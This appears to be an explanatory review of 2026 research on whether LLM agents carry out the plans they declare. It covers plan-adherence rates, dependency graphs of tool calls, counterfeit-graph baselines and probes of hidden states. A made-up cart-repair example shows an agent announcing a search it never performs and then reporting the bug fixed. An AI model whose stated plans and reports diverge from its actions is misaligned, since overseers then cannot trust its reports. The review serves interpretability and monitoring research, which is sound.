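*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents in a loop keep to their own plans. Three models each wrote a plan and then worked with it in their context. A program checked whether every step it could match to an action appeared in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between.

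On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the models kept to the plan in 12% to 25% of runs. The range was 22% to 27% on simulated household tasks, 28% to 45% on one set of web tasks, and 42% to 68% on another.

Agents kept to longer plans less often. On the household tasks, Qwen3.6-35B kept to 37% of plans with four or five steps and 10% of those with six or seven. Part of this drop occurs because a longer plan has more steps to miss. But if each step had an independent 80% chance of a match, agents would keep to 33% of five-step plans and 21% of seven-step plans, which is a smaller drop than the one observed.

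The exact percentages are uncertain because it is hard to decide whether an action carries out a planned step. On 100 household runs, the program's agreement with two human annotators was 0.31 and 0.34 (kappa), and the annotators' agreement with each other was only slightly higher, at 0.35.

Oota and colleagues also built executors, software that carries out a declared plan step by step. They didn't check the order of steps in these runs, because the software guarantees it. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 36% in the loop to 44% with the best executor. This improvement is a good reason to use executors, but their orderly logs provide little evidence about planning in the model.

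The order of an agent's steps can also come from the prompt or from training. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a harness for repairing bugs. Its standard prompt includes instructions to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. Without these instructions, Devstral-small still followed this order in most runs, while two DeepSeek models mostly went straight from finding the code to patching it. A run that matches the prompt's plan is therefore weak evidence that the model was following that plan.

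How analysts label calls can add more order. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues label a newly written test as reproduction if it comes before the first edit to the code, and as validation if it comes after a patch. These definitions guarantee part of the expected order, because they always place reproduction before the first patch and validation after it.

Leaving the plan isn't always a mistake. *From Plan to Action* describes runs in which the model wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug and then got stuck trying to satisfy it. Without the instruction to reproduce the bug, the same model wrote a correct patch. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) also reports steps outside the prescribed plan in successful repairs and interprets them as productive.

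### What each step relied on

The log of the cart repair shows that the agent read two files before its edit, but not whether the edit relied on both. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example where the difference between order and dependence matters. A booking agent reads a price, holds a reservation and confirms it. If the price changes before the confirmation, the run fails even though every step ran in order.

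GRADE represents a run as a graph with two layers. The execution layer comes directly from the log and shows which agent acted and in what order. The dependency layer links each step to the earlier steps whose results it used. Since logs don't state this, Zhao grades each dependency edge by the evidence for it:

- *observed*, if the log shows the access, such as an edit to a named file;
- *declared*, if developers added logging to record what each step read and wrote;
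- *inferred*, if the analyst assumes it, for instance by assuming that each step used every earlier step.

Even an observed edge shows only that two steps touched the same thing. In coding runs, Zhao links each use of a file to the most recent earlier use of that file. For the five tool calls in the cart repair, this rule gives four edges:

| Tool call | Earlier calls it depends on |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the test | None |
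| 2. Read the cart code | None |
| 3. Edit the cart code | 2 |
| 4. Format the cart code | 3 |
| 5. Run the tests | 1 and 4 |

The rule adds no link between reading the test and editing the code, although the model learned about the empty cart from the test. That information passed through the model's reasoning, which the rule doesn't take into account. For one set of customer-service runs, Zhao instead links every database change to all earlier reads. A rule like that would add the missing edge here, but also edges from any files the model read and ignored.

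Zhao summarises the dependency layer with four counts, each divided by the number of steps. Density uses the number of edges, and depth uses the length of the longest chain. "Blast" uses the largest number of steps that rely directly on any one step, and "audit" uses the largest number of earlier steps that any one step relies on. When only tool calls are counted, the cart repair scores 4/5 = 0.8 for density, 3/5 = 0.6 for depth, 1/5 = 0.2 for blast and 2/5 = 0.4 for audit.

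### Run size and fake graphs

If these numbers help predict which runs fail, dependencies might be the reason, but so might the length of the run. Longer runs have more edges, and they may also fail more or less often. Zhao's baseline therefore predicts failure from run size alone, using the numbers of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. The dependency layer gets credit only for

gain = AUC(run size + dependencies) − AUC(run size).

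This baseline is most clearly needed when an analyst assumes that each step used every earlier one. A run of n steps then has n(n − 1)/2 dependency edges, or 10 for the five tool calls above. The graph has many edges but contains no information beyond the number of steps.

Zhao also built fake dependency layers. The most important kind, a degree-matched counterfeit, keeps how many earlier steps each step depends on but changes which ones. In a counterfeit of the cart repair, the test run might depend on calls 2 and 3 instead of 1 and 4, and the formatting on call 1 instead of 3. Depth would fall to 0.4 and blast would rise to 0.4, while density and audit would stay the same. If it matters which steps depend on which, the real layer should predict failure better than the fake one.

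The data were 3,114 public runs from six collections, and all their dependency edges were graded "observed". The table gives the AUC for predicting failure.

| Collection | Type of task | Runs (tasks) | Run size only | With real dependencies | With degree-matched fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench | Customer service | 660 (165) | 0.619 | 0.665 | 0.654 |
| SWE-agent | Code repair | 600 (35) | 0.628 | 0.713 | 0.710 |
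| SWE-Gym | Code repair | 376 (376) | 0.663 | 0.804 | 0.811 |
| OpenHands | Code repair | 600 (574) | 0.698 | 0.695 | 0.693 |
| tau2-bench | Customer service | 278 (278) | 0.722 | 0.706 | 0.713 |
| AgentRewardBench | Web browsing | 600 (203) | 0.765 | 0.756 | 0.761 |

Real dependencies improved prediction on the first three collections, but two of these gains disappeared under closer checks. SWE-agent has only 35 tasks, so a predictor can learn to recognise a task that usually fails. When Zhao put all runs of each task in either the training set or the test set, the gain of 0.085 became a loss of 0.011.

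On SWE-Gym, the gain seems to come from run length. The baseline only adds up weighted counts, so it misses any curved relationship between length and failure. The dependency features can capture such a relationship because Zhao divides them by length. When Zhao added 1/n and log n to the baseline, the gain fell from 0.142 to −0.006. The graph that assumes every step used every earlier one scored 0.828 here, higher than the real dependencies.

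The gain on tau-bench remained after both checks, though grouping runs by task reduced it to 0.028. It is still uncertain because the confidence interval includes zero when the analysis accounts for the choice of tasks.

The fake graphs did about as well as the real ones. Zhao had predicted that the real layer would beat the degree-matched fakes, but it didn't do so on any of the six collections after correction for multiple tests. Density and audit are identical in the real and fake graphs, so only the other two features could differ. The result therefore doesn't show that real dependencies are irrelevant.

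Zhao also trained the predictor on five collections and tested it on the sixth. Run size alone did worse than chance on tau-bench (0.436) and SWE-Gym (0.359), because it related to failure differently there. Adding the dependency features raised these scores to 0.553 and 0.590. But when Zhao used a more flexible predictor, the dependency features alone fell below chance on four of the six collections. The real layer had also beaten the fakes on SWE-Gym, but it fell behind them when Zhao removed the other coding collections from the training data.

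Probing uses very similar checks. The run-size baseline serves the same purpose as predicting a trace's length from the length of the question, and a fake graph resembles the shuffled labels that researchers use to test a probe.

### One repair in three records

The cart repair also produces reasoning text and hidden states. Suppose a researcher has trained a probe on earlier runs to predict whether the agent will look for other code that uses the faulty function before it edits anything. The probe's input is the last hidden state of each model call. The table shows the records side by side, with made-up text and probe readings.

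| Model call | Reasoning text | Probe's probability of a search | Tool calls that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0–5 s) | "I'll read the test, find what else uses this function, then fix it." | 0.70 | Read the test |
| B (6–10 s) | "The cart is empty, so this divides by zero. I'll open the function." | 0.40 | Read the cart code |
| C (11–17 s) | "I'll return 0 for an empty cart." | 0.03 | Edit, format, run the tests |
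| D (from 22 s) | "The tests pass, so the bug is fixed." | – | None |

The text shows what the model wrote it would do. It includes a plan to find other uses of the function, but the agent never carried it out. Someone who labelled only the text would count the plan as a planning step, and a discourse graph would show a plan with no step that executes it.

The log records what the agent did. It contains no search and no sign that the model ever proposed one. The harness would have run formatting and testing after any edit, and the text never mentions either step before it happens, although the logged sequence of editing, formatting and testing looks like the work of a careful planner.

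The hidden states show what information about later steps was available at each point. The probe's reading falls from 0.70 to 0.40 during call B, which may be when the model dropped the search. Alternatively, the probe may have learned that agents that open the function this early seldom search first. The reading of 0.03 at the end of call C adds little, because the model has already written the edit by then.

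A researcher could also mistake the harness's rule for a plan. A probe trained to predict whether a test run comes next would succeed at the end of call C just by detecting that the model had requested an edit.

To line up the records, the researcher needs each model call's start and end times and the text it produced. She can then recompute the hidden states from the text and match each token to its call. Parallel calls can overlap in time, so she should also match them by span ID. The log usually has no times for individual tokens, but their order within a call is enough to place a probe reading before or after a particular sentence.

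### The two kinds of analysis compared

*Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model's reasoning from orchestration, in which software decides which operations are ready, starts them and delivers their results. A call graph mixes the two, whereas a chain of thought contains only reasoning.

| | Planning in the chain of thought | Call graph |
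|---|---|---|
| What the researcher observes | Reasoning text and hidden states | Calls, their order and, if logged, their inputs and results |
| What she infers | How steps relate, and whether the model represented later steps in advance | Which earlier results each call relied on |
| What made the structure | The model, in response to its prompt | The model, the harness or both |
| Unit of analysis | A sentence, a token or a hidden state | A whole call |
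| Access needed | The full text, and the weights for hidden states | The harness's log |
| Intervention | Resample a sentence or patch a hidden state | Block a call, or replay the run with a different result |
| Typical false finding | A probe detects the topic or position, and the researcher reports a plan | Software imposes the order, and the researcher credits the model |

The grid-world agent chose one move per model call, so its call graph would show the moves it made but not any longer route its hidden states might have represented. Conversely, a probe on one model's hidden states would miss a plan the developer had written into the harness.

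By intervening on calls, a researcher can answer some questions that the cart repair leaves open. To find out whether the model would have tested its own edit, she can turn off the automatic test run and count how often the model requests one. To check whether the edit relied on the test file, she can replay the run with that file's contents hidden and see whether the model still handles the empty cart. She needs many replays of each version, since the model's choices vary between runs. She also needs to run them in a copy of the environment, because a repeated call could otherwise send a real email or charge a real card.

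Neither intervention shows when the model decided on a step. If the model requests a test run after every edit, it may have planned the test from the start or decided on it after seeing the edit succeed. Distinguishing these cases requires the text or hidden states from before the edit.

### Reading the call graph from hidden states

In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) connect the two kinds of work by probing a model for the dependencies between an agent's calls. They ran Qwen3-32B as a customer-service agent on tau-bench and saved its hidden states at the end of each tool call. They counted a call as dependent on an earlier one if its arguments repeated at least four consecutive characters of the earlier call's output. They then tested whether a linear probe could identify these dependencies from the hidden states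 for each pair of calls.

The probe's AUROC was 0.869 on 1,129 pairs from 105 runs. A baseline that used only the positions of the calls reached 0.792, because customer-service runs tend to follow the same sequence of looking up the user, finding the order and changing it. Adding the tools' names and the overlap in wording raised the baseline to 0.830. The hidden states therefore contain some information beyond these cues, but the cues alone are enough to match much of the probe's performance.

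Matching four characters can create false dependencies between calls. When Sun and Kazakov counted only complete IDs passed from one call to another, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.947 and the position baseline's fell to 0.658, so accidental matches are unlikely to explain the result.

However, the probe used the hidden state from the end of the later call, when the model had already written that call's arguments, including any ID it had copied, so it did not have to predict a future call. Evidence of a plan would require decoding the dependency before the model began to write the later call.

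They also patched the hidden states at the earlier call with states from a run that had a different dependency. In one late layer, this slightly shifted the probe's reading at the later call towards the other run's dependency, but the agent's next tool call never changed to match.
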